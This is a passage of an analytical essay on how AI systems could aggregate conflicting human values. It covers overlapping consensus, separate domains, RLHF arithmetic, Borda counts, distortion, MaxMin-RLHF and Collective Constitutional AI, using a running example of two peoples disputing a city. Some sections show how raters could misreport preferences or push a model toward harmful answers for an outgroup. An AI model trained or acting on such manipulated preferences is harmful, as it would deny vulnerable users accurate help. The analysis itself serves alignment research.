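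A shared evolved tendency might even make the conflict worse. Dearnaley suggests that people who grow up in danger may put more weight on social cohesion. If this is a human universal, it belongs in his definition of human values. Two peoples who grew up during a war would then share this tendency, and each would unite against the other.

Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, borrows John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus instead of looking for a common source of values. Rawls thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how to live however long they argued. They can still agree on principles for a limited subject, such as the state, each for different reasons. A Northerner may refuse to bomb hospitals because her scripture forbids it, and a Southerner because he might need one, but an AI needs only the conclusion they share.

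Human rights are the best candidate Gabriel discusses. Some people believe in them because they consider human life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have proved a good way to promote welfare. Philosophers have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights have also had some success in curbing state violence.

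But the rights that nearly everyone endorses are negative ones, such as the right not to be attacked, which rule out certain actions without giving an AI goals. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give it goals, but Gabriel says that they have much less support around the world. He also notes that human rights mainly concern what states owe to individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of an AI. Nor do these rights determine which of two peoples should govern a city. International law recognises a right of peoples to self-determination, but both would claim it.

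Gabriel thinks letting each society's AI follow that society's own consensus can work only up to a point, partly because some societies support oppressive practices, and partly because decent people from different groups often come into conflict over what is right. If the Northern and Southern AIs each follow their own society's principles of justice, each will have principled grounds for taking the city.

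Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". Companies wrote more of the 84 documents than any other kind of author did, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing them. Adding a group can only shrink an intersection, so a fuller survey would probably find no more agreement than has been found so far.

### Can a powerful AI avoid upsetting anyone?

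Thomas Cederborg argues that a powerful AI can't make any Pareto improvement in a population of billions. He imagines two men, Gregg and Jeff, who each believe that an AI with great power has a duty to punish heretics. Neither would tolerate the existence of an AI that neglects this duty, no matter how much influence over the future he was offered in return. If each regards the other as a heretic, an AI that punishes Jeff makes Jeff worse off, and an AI that leaves Jeff alone is unacceptable to Gregg, so in either case one of them would rather the AI did not exist.

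Gregg might rate a world without a powerful AI at 0.5, a world whose AI punishes heretics at 1, and every world with a tolerant AI at 0.4 or less, however well it treated him. These ratings violate none of the expected-utility axioms. Even if only one person in a billion feels as Gregg does, a population of eight billion will contain about eight such people, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 3,000.

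However, Pareto improvements become possible again if the makers compare each action with a world in which the AI exists and does nothing. Gregg objects to the existence of a tolerant AI. In that world it already exists and is neglecting its duty, so curing a stranger's cancer need not make things any worse in his eyes. The makers would have overruled Gregg once, by switching the AI on, and could respect his wishes from then on. They might defend switching it on by saying that somebody else would have built a tolerant AI anyway, if that were true.

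The argument also depends on there being people whose objections no benefit could offset. Suppose instead that a fanatic loses one unit of utility for each extra year of healthy life that a heretic gets, and gains one unit for each extra year of his own. An AI could give nine heretics a year each and the fanatic ten years, and all ten would be better off. But the fanatic would receive more years the more people he hated, which is little better than the bargaining rules that reward threats.

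If the AI ignores wishes about other people's lives, Gregg's and the fanatic's wishes no longer count, but some people will still lose out in ordinary ways. A cure for cancer, for example, disappoints the heir who expected to inherit next month and puts some oncologists out of work. An AI that made everyone much richer could compensate these people if it could find them all.

So Cederborg seems to be right about strict unanimity, if the alternative is a world without the AI. That is a good reason not to make Pareto improvement a condition for acting, but a weaker reason to give up on agreement. A commenter on *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* says that he only wants an AI to improve the world in ways that would please almost everyone, such as saving a person who is dying of cancer. He accepts that some people's wish for dominance may never be satisfied. His hope is reasonable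 for cancer, but it leaves out the Northerners and Southerners, among whom the wish to govern the city is common.

### A separate domain for everyone

Some conflicts disappear when people live apart. An AI could give each group, or each person, a separate domain with its own land and resources, and serve the values of whoever lives there. This is the most practical way to pursue a union of value sets. Opponents of a cure for old age could refuse it at home while their neighbours took it. Even two groups that each believe "my people should rule here" could both be satisfied if "here" meant a different place for each.

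This can satisfy everybody only if people care about nothing outside their own domains. A Southerner who is horrified by cruelty to animals still cares when it happens across the border, and a missionary still fears for the souls of his neighbours there. Both peoples also want the same city. Splitting it would leave each with only half, and building a second one elsewhere would not console someone whose grandparents are buried in the first.

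Yudkowsky considered an AI that serves individuals separately and rejected it as a starting point, though not as a final arrangement. He argues that if humanity decides together first, it can later give each person a separate domain, but if everyone starts with a separate domain, humanity as a whole has no process for redesigning the system. Any mistake the programmers made in the rules between domains would then be permanent. He says he would favour starting with individuals if only the reverse change were possible.

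The programmers would also have to decide permanently who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky would begin with the billions of people alive today and let them decide later whether to admit chimpanzees. When Christian Rovner, the reader who worried about majorities, said that a minority should have power over itself but not over others, Yudkowsky answered that Rovner was already assuming the individual scheme. Yudkowsky admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to start with a process that allows coercion, but he chooses the collective process because he isn't sure that it is correct.

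This is a strong argument against making borders permanent, but a less convincing one for deciding together, because a collective process can also take irreversible steps. Yudkowsky's selfish 80 percent, for example, could permanently take away everyone else's vote. Designers could give a system of domains a procedure for changing its borders, but that procedure would need an aggregation rule, and both peoples would care a great deal about which rule it used.

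### Borders, children and exit

Someone also has to enforce the arrangement from day to day. Rivers, smoke, diseases and radio broadcasts cross borders. The dam stands entirely on Southern land but can flood Northern farms. An AI that polices the border has to decide whether releasing the water is an internal matter, and it must be stronger than either side's own AI to enforce its decision.

Domains don't remove conflicts between the people inside them. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* describes a household robot serving two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. It can't always please all five. Giving each a separate domain would be absurd for the toddler and cruel to the grandparent, so the robot still has to weigh their wishes against each other.

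Children are the hardest case, because they don't choose the domain they are born into. If parents control it completely, a hostile group can raise children who have never heard anything good about their neighbours. If an outside authority protects the children, it has to decide which upbringings are harmful, and every group will want to influence that decision. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. That seems right, but the rule would apply in every domain, whether or not the people there accept it.

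A right to leave would protect adults better than any list of approved customs. To use it, a woman must know that other places exist, be able to reach the border, and find a domain that will admit her. She may also have to leave her children behind. An owner might create new minds inside a domain and never tell them about the outside. Some groups regard leaving as betrayal and would refuse to let members go, so an AI that enforces the right to leave would impose a value they reject.

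A union of this kind therefore depends on a small set of rules that apply everywhere, covering at least borders, children and exit. If every group accepts these rules, they are part of the intersection, and if some groups don't, the AI imposes the rules on them. The makers still have to decide what is common to everyone, even if they give each group a separate domain.

### Giving every view a share

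John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that even someone who only wants a future that is good by his own standards should favor giving everyone a say. He may be wrong about morality, and if an AI aligned to his mistaken values gained control of everything, it might destroy everything of value. If everyone has a say, every moral theory is represented, so if a few things are worth astronomically more than all the rest, somebody will probably pursue them.

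Uncertainty about which moral theory is right is not enough to justify dividing resources among them. Suppose there are ten theories, each equally likely to be right, and that only resources used according to the correct theory produce anything good. Giving each theory a tenth of the resources secures 10 percent of the possible value. Giving everything to a theory picked at random has a 10 percent chance of securing all of it. The expected value is the same, so sharing is better only for someone who dislikes the gamble, or if followers of different theories can trade, or if trying to win everything would start a war. A person who is 30 percent confident in his own theory would expect three times as much value from imposing it as from sharing equally. People are usually more confident than that, and fanatics are much more confident.

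John's proposal is also not neutral between values, because a person who thinks heretics deserve no say will see it as a defeat. Everyone would accept a smaller share in return for a guarantee, so the proposal is closer to an insurance policy than to a union in which every value is satisfied.

In 2025 Joel Leibo and colleagues compared a good society to a patchwork quilt that people keep sewing and mending. They doubted that rational people would eventually agree on one set of values, and thought AI should help people live together while they disagree. Different communities could have AI systems that follow different norms, with many centres of authority instead of one. Most societies already work roughly like this. For example, Northerners and Southerners who disagree about God may still share a market, where everyone understands which topics to avoid.

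A patchwork is more flexible than permanent domains, because people can belong to several communities and change the boundaries between them. It suits disagreements that people can leave unsettled, such as which holidays to keep, but the two peoples must settle who commands the city's police. A patchwork might help by dividing control, so that one people runs the port and the other the shrine, but this only works if they value those things differently. It also needs some way to stop a community from destroying the arrangement if its AI becomes much stronger than the others'.

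### What each leaves to fight about

To compare the two approaches, suppose each of two peoples divides ten points of value among the things it wants. Each gives six points to safety and health, one to schools in its own language, and three to sole rule of the city. The schools would take money from the hospitals, so neither people supports the other's schools.

| Approach | What each people can count on | What it loses | What is left to fight about |
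|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 6 points | The school, worth 1 point | The city, worth 3 points, and what counts as shared |
| Separate domains | 7 points, less the cost of the border | Any say over how people live next door | The city, worth 3 points, and the size of domains, the border and exit |

With these numbers, separate domains are better if each people loses less than one point because of the border. Separate domains preserve the differences that an intersection ignores, and for peoples with rich and distinctive ways of life, those differences could be worth much more than a school. An intersection is better when the peoples live on the same streets, because separating them would mean moving families out of their homes.

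As the number of groups grows, the intersection can lose some of the six shared points. Separate domains can keep them, but each group then has more neighbours to quarrel with. Two groups have one relationship to manage, ten have 45, and fifty have 1,225. Greater abundance would make it easier to give every group a generous domain, but it wouldn't let more than one group have the city to itself.

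Neither approach addresses the three points the peoples are fighting over. An intersection leaves the city with whoever holds it when the AI starts work, so an army that captures it the week before keeps it. If the peoples get separate domains instead, whoever draws the boundaries decides who gets the city.

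## What language-model training does with opposed preferences

Most companies that make language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers, rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The models do not currently use an intersection or a union of people's values, or a sum of everyone's utilities. But when the people comparing answers disagree, the training still turns their preferences into one pattern of behaviour, so it contains an aggregation rule even if nobody chose one.

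### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three steps of RLHF. First, engineers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on examples of good answers. Suppose that the resulting model, when asked who should govern the disputed city, names the North (answer A) half the time and the South (answer B) the other half.

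In the second step, raters say which answer they prefer, and the company fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the raters' choices:

chance of preferring A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If 60 percent of the raters are Northerners who always pick A, and 40 percent are Southerners who always pick B, the best-fitting gap between the scores for A and B is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked A six times out of ten. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the public is divided or unsure.

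The third step adjusts the model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. It maximises

average score − w × distance from the starting model

where w is the penalty weight. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. With two possible answers, the best solution multiplies the starting odds of A by e^(gap/w). Here the starting odds are even, so a penalty weight of 0.1 makes them e^4.05, or about 58 to 1. The trained model names the North about 98 percent of the time.

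| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, w = 1 | Model gives A, w = 0.5 | Model gives A, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model's answers split in exactly the same proportions as the raters. Smaller weights exaggerate the majority. The shift toward the majority is more gradual than in a plain sum, where a majority of one person can decide everything, but when the public is split 60 to 40, a model trained with a small weight still gives the majority's answer almost every time.

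The result also depends on the starting model. If that model named the North only 1 percent of the time, the same raters and penalty would raise this to 37 percent. The 98 percent figure is an illustration rather than a prediction, because real models choose among a great many possible answers and their training may stop well short of the best solution.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

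With more than two answers, the reward model can rank them by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this ranking occurs when the data leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as who the raters are. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons in which every pair of answers comes up equally often.

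The Borda count of an answer depends on which other answers raters see. Suppose the 60 Northerners and 40 Southerners also see a badly written version of the Southern answer, which everyone ranks below the well-written one.

| Answer | Preferred to "North" | Preferred to "South", well written | Preferred to "South", badly written | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North should govern | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
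| South should govern, well written | 40% | – | 100% | **0.7** |
| South should govern, badly written | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

"North should govern" beats both rivals head-to-head, but the well-written Southern answer gets the highest score because it beats its clumsy copy every time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda counting, which can fail to select an option that would win every two-way vote. In RLHF, raters normally compare answers that a model has written, so which side wins could depend on how often the model happens to write each kind of answer.

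The Northerners could counter this by lying. If they all claimed to prefer the badly written Southern answer to the well-written one, the counts would become 0.6 for the Northern answer, 0.4 for the good Southern answer and 0.5 for the bad one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport. But a rater would need to know roughly how the others will vote, and most have no idea.

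Borda counts can also differ from average utility. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students applying to American colleges. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The well-off students benefit slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

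Borda counts normally put answers in the same order as average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer. That might be roughly true of disagreements about writing style, but not of the grant, which matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many it has, because two populations with different averages can produce identical comparisons.

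They don't conclude that training should simply give strong preferences more weight. That would help the poorer students, but they warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The earlier examples of Bob and the fanatics support this warning.

They propose making disagreement visible with a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of the prompts written to trick chatbots. When they took a cautious approach and judged each answer by the low end of its range, one version of the new model reduced the figure to 13 percent. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell only slightly,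 from 68 to 66 percent.

Caution works well for dangerous requests because refusing them is usually safe. In the city example, the Northern and Southern answers would both get widely varying scores, so a cautious model would avoid both and say something bland.

### How far the result can fall below the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility training on comparisons can lose. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and is more consistent when more is at stake. A number β describes how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. The chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

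1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Suppose β is 5, and a hospital's chatbot can add a paragraph to its answer on where Southerners can find an interpreter. Of 100 raters, 20 are Southerners who value the longer answer at 1 and the shorter one at 0. The other 80 are Northerners who value the shorter answer at 0.1 and the longer one at 0. Southerners pick the longer answer 99 percent of the time, and Northerners pick the shorter one 62 percent of the time. The longer answer wins almost exactly half of the comparisons, although its average value is 0.20 and the shorter answer's is 0.08. With 81 Northerners and 19 Southerners, the shorter answer would get the higher score.

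Strong preferences affect this model because people who care a lot choose more consistently. But once someone chooses the same answer every time, caring more makes no difference.

Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. The table shows the results of their formulas for three values of β when training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

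| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Highest distortion possible under RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 | 25 |

The third column applies when there are many possible answers and each person makes one comparison, so some loss is unavoidable whatever the company does with the data.

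RLHF can do far worse once the penalty applies. For example, nearly everyone might love answer C and mildly like A, while a tiny minority loves only B. Raters mostly compare A and B with C, and both usually lose. B loses slightly less often because of its few devoted supporters, so it gets a higher score than A. If the starting model almost never gives C, the penalty prevents training from making C common, and the model gives B, which hardly anyone likes. In cases like this, distortion can grow exponentially with β.

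An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this problem. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum in the table, with or without a penalty. But it does no more for the minority in the 60 to 40 split over the city. Without a penalty, it names the North every time, because any mix that includes the Southern answer would lose to always giving the Northern one.

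A method with low distortion also protects a minority only as well as maximizing average utility would. In the town of 70 hostile Northerners and 30 Southerners, a method with no distortion would close the Southern hospital. Researchers have since begun to study guarantees for separate groups, as in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026).

### Training for the worst-off group

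MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts raters into groups by the choices they make, fits a separate reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise whichever group's score is currently lowest.

The first experiment showed how ordinary RLHF affects a minority. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, played raters with two different sets of preferences, in groups of varying size. The table gives the share of each group's choices that a single reward model predicted correctly.

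| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

For a minority outnumbered two to one, the reward model is already no better than guessing, which would be right 50 percent of the time. At ten to one, the minority would do better if the company reversed the reward model's rankings.

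The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 judge how often their answers beat the original model's. With ordinary training on groups of equal size, the answers won 56 percent of comparisons by the first group's standards and 52 percent by the second's. When the group sizes were ten to one, they won 55 and 45 percent. With MaxMin-RLHF, they won 57.5 and 60 percent. The result is promising, but the researchers used only 50 test questions, so small differences may be due to chance, and no human raters took part.

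In another experiment, four-fifths of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive, and one-fifth wanted them to be short. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Neither group minded what the other wanted, so the same reviews could satisfy both. The experiment shows that ordinary training can neglect a minority even when serving it would hardly disadvantage the majority.

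When preferences conflict, the method needs a scale to determine which group is worst off. Suppose each group values the answer that favours its own side at 1 and the other at 0. To protect the worse-off group, the model should name each side half the time, however large the groups are. Adding 0.5 to both of the Southerners' values doesn't change which answers they pick, because their choices depend only on the difference between the values, but the model should now name the North 75 percent of the time. The company can't learn from raters' choices which zero point is right. Adding utilities avoids this particular problem.

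The method is also vulnerable to people who are hard to please. If one group would be content only with answers that humiliate another, that group would usually be the worst-off, and training would keep pushing the model toward those answers.

### Principles that two opinion groups accept

Some developers also train models on written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares answers using a list of principles, and these comparisons replace some human comparisons. The constitution Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the company's own judgement, among other sources. This moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, when someone decides which principles go on the list.

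In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public propose principles for an AI to follow. The team recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the team removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse.

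The software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The team then ranked each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the shares of each group that agree:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Like Nash's bargaining rule, this method multiplies the groups' scores, so a statement that one group rejects scores badly however popular it is with the other. The example below uses invented figures for a town that is 70 percent Northern.

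| Statement | Northerners who agree | Southerners who agree | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should say the city belongs to the North | 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.05 |
| The AI should explain both peoples' claims | 80% | 85% | 82% | 0.68 |
| The AI should not insult anyone | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

The first statement would easily win an ordinary vote but has almost no chance here. The second would also fail, because the experiment's cut-off was about 0.72. With two groups, a statement reaches that score only if about 85 percent of each group agree. Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off so that their list would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

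*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects a group that the software detects. But if a small minority ends up inside a larger group, its objections barely lower the score. When a tenth of one group rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the score is still 0.9.

The participants agreed more than one might expect of Americans at a politically divided time. The median statement scored 0.70. Only about half the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's, and the public put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

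Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It more readily answered questions that evidence could settle, and explained, for example, why scientists know the moon landings were real. It more often declined to give an opinion on political questions, so its answers matched the views of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, slightly less well than the other model's did.

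So the public's principles made the model say less where people disagree, without tilting it towards either side. That is tolerable for questions about politics, as long as the user can look elsewhere. But participants voted on each principle separately, so they didn't decide which should give way when two conflict. Huang and colleagues left that to the model, which would matter for an AI with real power.

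### Statements that a divided group can sign

An AI can also help people find wording they agree on. Researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate, in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements for the whole group. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks the winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine repeats the process using their criticisms.

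Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56 percent preferred the machine's. Groups were less divided on the question afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share. When the researchers removed parts of the system to compare their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

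The narrowing of opinions suggests that people weren't just responding to smooth prose. But agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection from the critic Volpe, who says that Habermas himself never argued that debate should aim at consensus. Northerners and Southerners might feel closer after both signing a call for just government, though each side still thinks only its own government would be just.

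The voting rule protects the minority less than the results suggest. Tessler and colleagues give as the example the Schulze method, which satisfies the Condorcet criterion, so a solid majority would always get the statement it likes best. The minority did well partly because the candidate statements were all attempts at common ground.

Later work has tried to involve more people. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes giving them AI representatives that deliberate for them. That would save time, but if opinions narrow because people hear the other side, those who send a representative may miss that effect.

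Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find the values behind people's slogans instead of a statement they could all agree to. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what participants would pay attention to in choosing a response and summarised this on a card, instead of recording answers such as "pro-choice" or "follow your religious leader". One card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another about helping her find someone with more life experience to talk to.

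Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for a given situation. Their judgements form a network called a moral graph, with arrows from each card to the ones people found wiser. The cards with the most support are meant to guide the AI. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the result fair even if their own card wasn't judged the wisest. Cards from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose in the ranking, although nobody had designed the system to treat these women as experts.

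This seems a good way to discover that two people who vote differently would give a frightened girl similar advice. But participants judged advice to a third person, and none of them had to give anything up. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their approach is not best suited to situations that are "fundamentally about win-lose power dynamics", which fairly describes the dispute over the city. They also left training a model on the graph to later work.

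### What people ask for in their own words

Raters who pick one of two answers can't explain their choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) therefore studied 1,500 people's written descriptions of how an AI should behave. The descriptions came from PRISM, an earlier survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. One researcher sorted the descriptions by the values they mentioned, and a second independently checked a tenth of them.

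Truthfulness was the most popular request, made by 49 percent of respondents, and no other value reached 25 percent. But respondents meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts with sources, some wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that they thought other people were too squeamish to mention. An AI could satisfy all three groups when asked for the boiling point of water, but probably not when asked about the history of a disputed city.

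Opinion was openly split on two other subjects.

| Subject | Mentioned it | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that behaves like a human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Limits on what the AI will say | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

The last three columns are shares of those who mentioned the subject. Suppose everyone with a clear view on human-like behaviour became a rater and always chose according to that view. About 63 percent of them would favour human-like behaviour. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to behave either way, the trained model would behave like a human more than 99 percent of the time.

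These answers were brief and spontaneous, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The two researchers agreed only moderately about which values a description expressed, and the survey had few respondents from Africa, Asia and South America. The survey is still useful evidence that people attach conditions to their wishes. Many wrote that the AI should do something "by default" or only "if requested", and a choice between two answers can't record such conditions.

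People may also choose against their own stated wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the survey's conversations between participants and AI systems. Twelve included answers with factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. In two cases the participant preferred the answer with the most mistakes, presumably without noticing them. A company that trained a model on those choices would reward it for making errors, even though the participants had asked for the truth.

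### Several answers from one model

If a single answer can't suit everyone, a model might give several. Researchers call this goal pluralistic alignment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three versions. When someone asks who should govern the city, a model with Overton pluralism gives the full range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from the point of view the user requests. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in some population hold it, so if 60 percent of the public would name the North, the model names it 60 percent of the time.

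In the two-answer example, RLHF would produce the third version if the starting model gave both answers equal probability and the penalty weight were 1. This version is the strangest of the three for users, because someone who asks once may hear "the South" and never learn that most people disagree. The first version, which lists the reasonable answers, seems best for political questions. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a Northerner who thinks the Southern claim is a lie will object to seeing it on the list.

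Steerable models can meet many of the wishes in the survey. Users can choose a friendly, human-sounding chatbot, or switch that style off if they find it creepy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that companies consider such personalisation. They add that methods from pluralistic alignment and voting theory had not yet reached widely available models.

All three versions work because a model can give different people different answers, or present several views in one answer. An AI that commands the city's police can describe both peoples' claims fairly, but it has to take orders from one government.

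### Raters who want to do harm

The people who took part in these experiments disagreed about political questions or about how an AI should behave, which is much milder than wanting each other to suffer. The arithmetic of RLHF gives a rough idea of what hostile raters could do. Suppose a Southern mother asks which medicine is safe for her child, and 60 percent of the raters are Northerners who would slightly prefer that she get a useless answer. If those Northerners always choose the useless answer, the model will give it to her about 98 percent of the time, assuming the same penalty as before and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer. An AI that added up utilities would probably help her, because her people have far more at stake. But a few fanatics do less damage under RLHF than in a sum, because seven raters who hate Southerners count for no more than seven who are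 mildly unkind.

Companies reduce this danger by telling raters what to judge. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recount that when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, it asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. A rater who follows these instructions sets aside his feelings about Southerners, so the company in effect filters out some hostile preferences before combining the rest. This works only to the extent that raters follow the instructions and the company defines harm well.

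Data from opinion surveys has no such filter. *PLURAL* (2026) turns answers to international surveys into a dataset for training language models. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset includes text defending that view. Its makers did not want to impose their own values, so they left the conflicts for others to resolve. A company that trains a model on this data will have to decide whether women's objections count for more than men's wish to be hired first.

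## Fights over who sets the AI's values

Whoever chooses an AI's data, aggregation rule and weights has a large say in which group gets the city. If Northerners would fight for the city, they might also fight over who makes those choices. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI that gave nobody a reason to fight over this.

### Advice for an enemy programmer

Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. Critics asked what he would say to someone like Dennis, who thinks fairness means that Dennis should own the world. Yudkowsky replied that anyone may advise him on what to do with the AI, but he will delete the adviser's own name before reading the advice. Advisers therefore can't claim the world for themselves, and since they don't want Dennis to have it either, their best option is to tell Yudkowsky to ignore all such claims.

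In his longer argument, he imagines that al-Qaeda programmers are about to build the first superintelligence. If they were careless, their AI would destroy everyone, as a careless university team's would. So he supposes that they keep all of al-Qaeda's morals but are clever enough to solve the technical problems and humble enough to worry that some mistake they can't see might ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even he would not ruin that future. Telling him to study the Qur'an would be useless, because he never would. They need advice that helps someone who is badly wrong without knowing it, and their best argument for it is that he would want them to follow it too.

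Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to rely on his extrapolated wishes instead of his present ones. They would also tell him to include the whole world, because they could never persuade him to include only Muslims. By their own reasoning, they should do the same.

This argument for impartiality is clever, but people can still favor their own group without naming it. A Southerner could advise the programmers to count everyone who now lives in the city, knowing that most of them are Southerners. The argument also works only if the programmers doubt themselves. A people that is sure it is right, and strong enough to build the AI alone, doesn't need a principle its enemies would accept.

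Even the humble programmers may agree because they expect the outcome to favor their side, which can't be true for both sides. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so Yudkowsky expects the programmers to ask for an extrapolation that goes far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. An atheist might accept the same extrapolation because he expects everyone to lose their faith. Both can agree as long as neither knows the outcome. Yudkowsky saw this problem. If the project needed a Last Judge to look at the outcome before launch, he would want the terrorists to take great care not to discover a future full of atheists and start to meddle.

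Nick Bostrom argues more modestly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that CEV would reduce the incentive to fight over who builds the AI. He imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who can each hope that his own vision will win completely. But he accepts that the programmers would still shape how the extrapolation works, which leaves some reason to fight for their job. Yudkowsky didn't know whether cautious projects that wanted to avoid a fight would have anything left to fight over. He thought that as long as the projects didn't know either, they could agree not to care.

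### What a permanent choice is worth

If an AI keeps following its first instructions, choosing those instructions is more like winning permanent control than winning an election, because people who lose an election can usually try again. Suppose a group values its first year of governing the city at 1, and each later year at 3 percent less than the one before. A four-year term is then worth about 3.8 to the group, and permanent control about 33.

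High stakes alone don't explain why people fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle of why sides go to war when war destroys things and a deal should leave both better off. In his example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting leaves each with $30 on average, so both would do better with any split between $31 and $69.

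Suppose that control of the AI is worth 100 to each people. The South is weaker and has a 30 percent chance of winning a fight, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. The South can expect 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 from fighting, and the North can expect 50.

| What the rule provides | Value to the South | Value to the North | Who would rather fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North decides everything | 0 | 100 | The South |
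| A split that favours the South | 60 | 40 | The North |
| A split that matches the odds of winning | 30 | 70 | Nobody |
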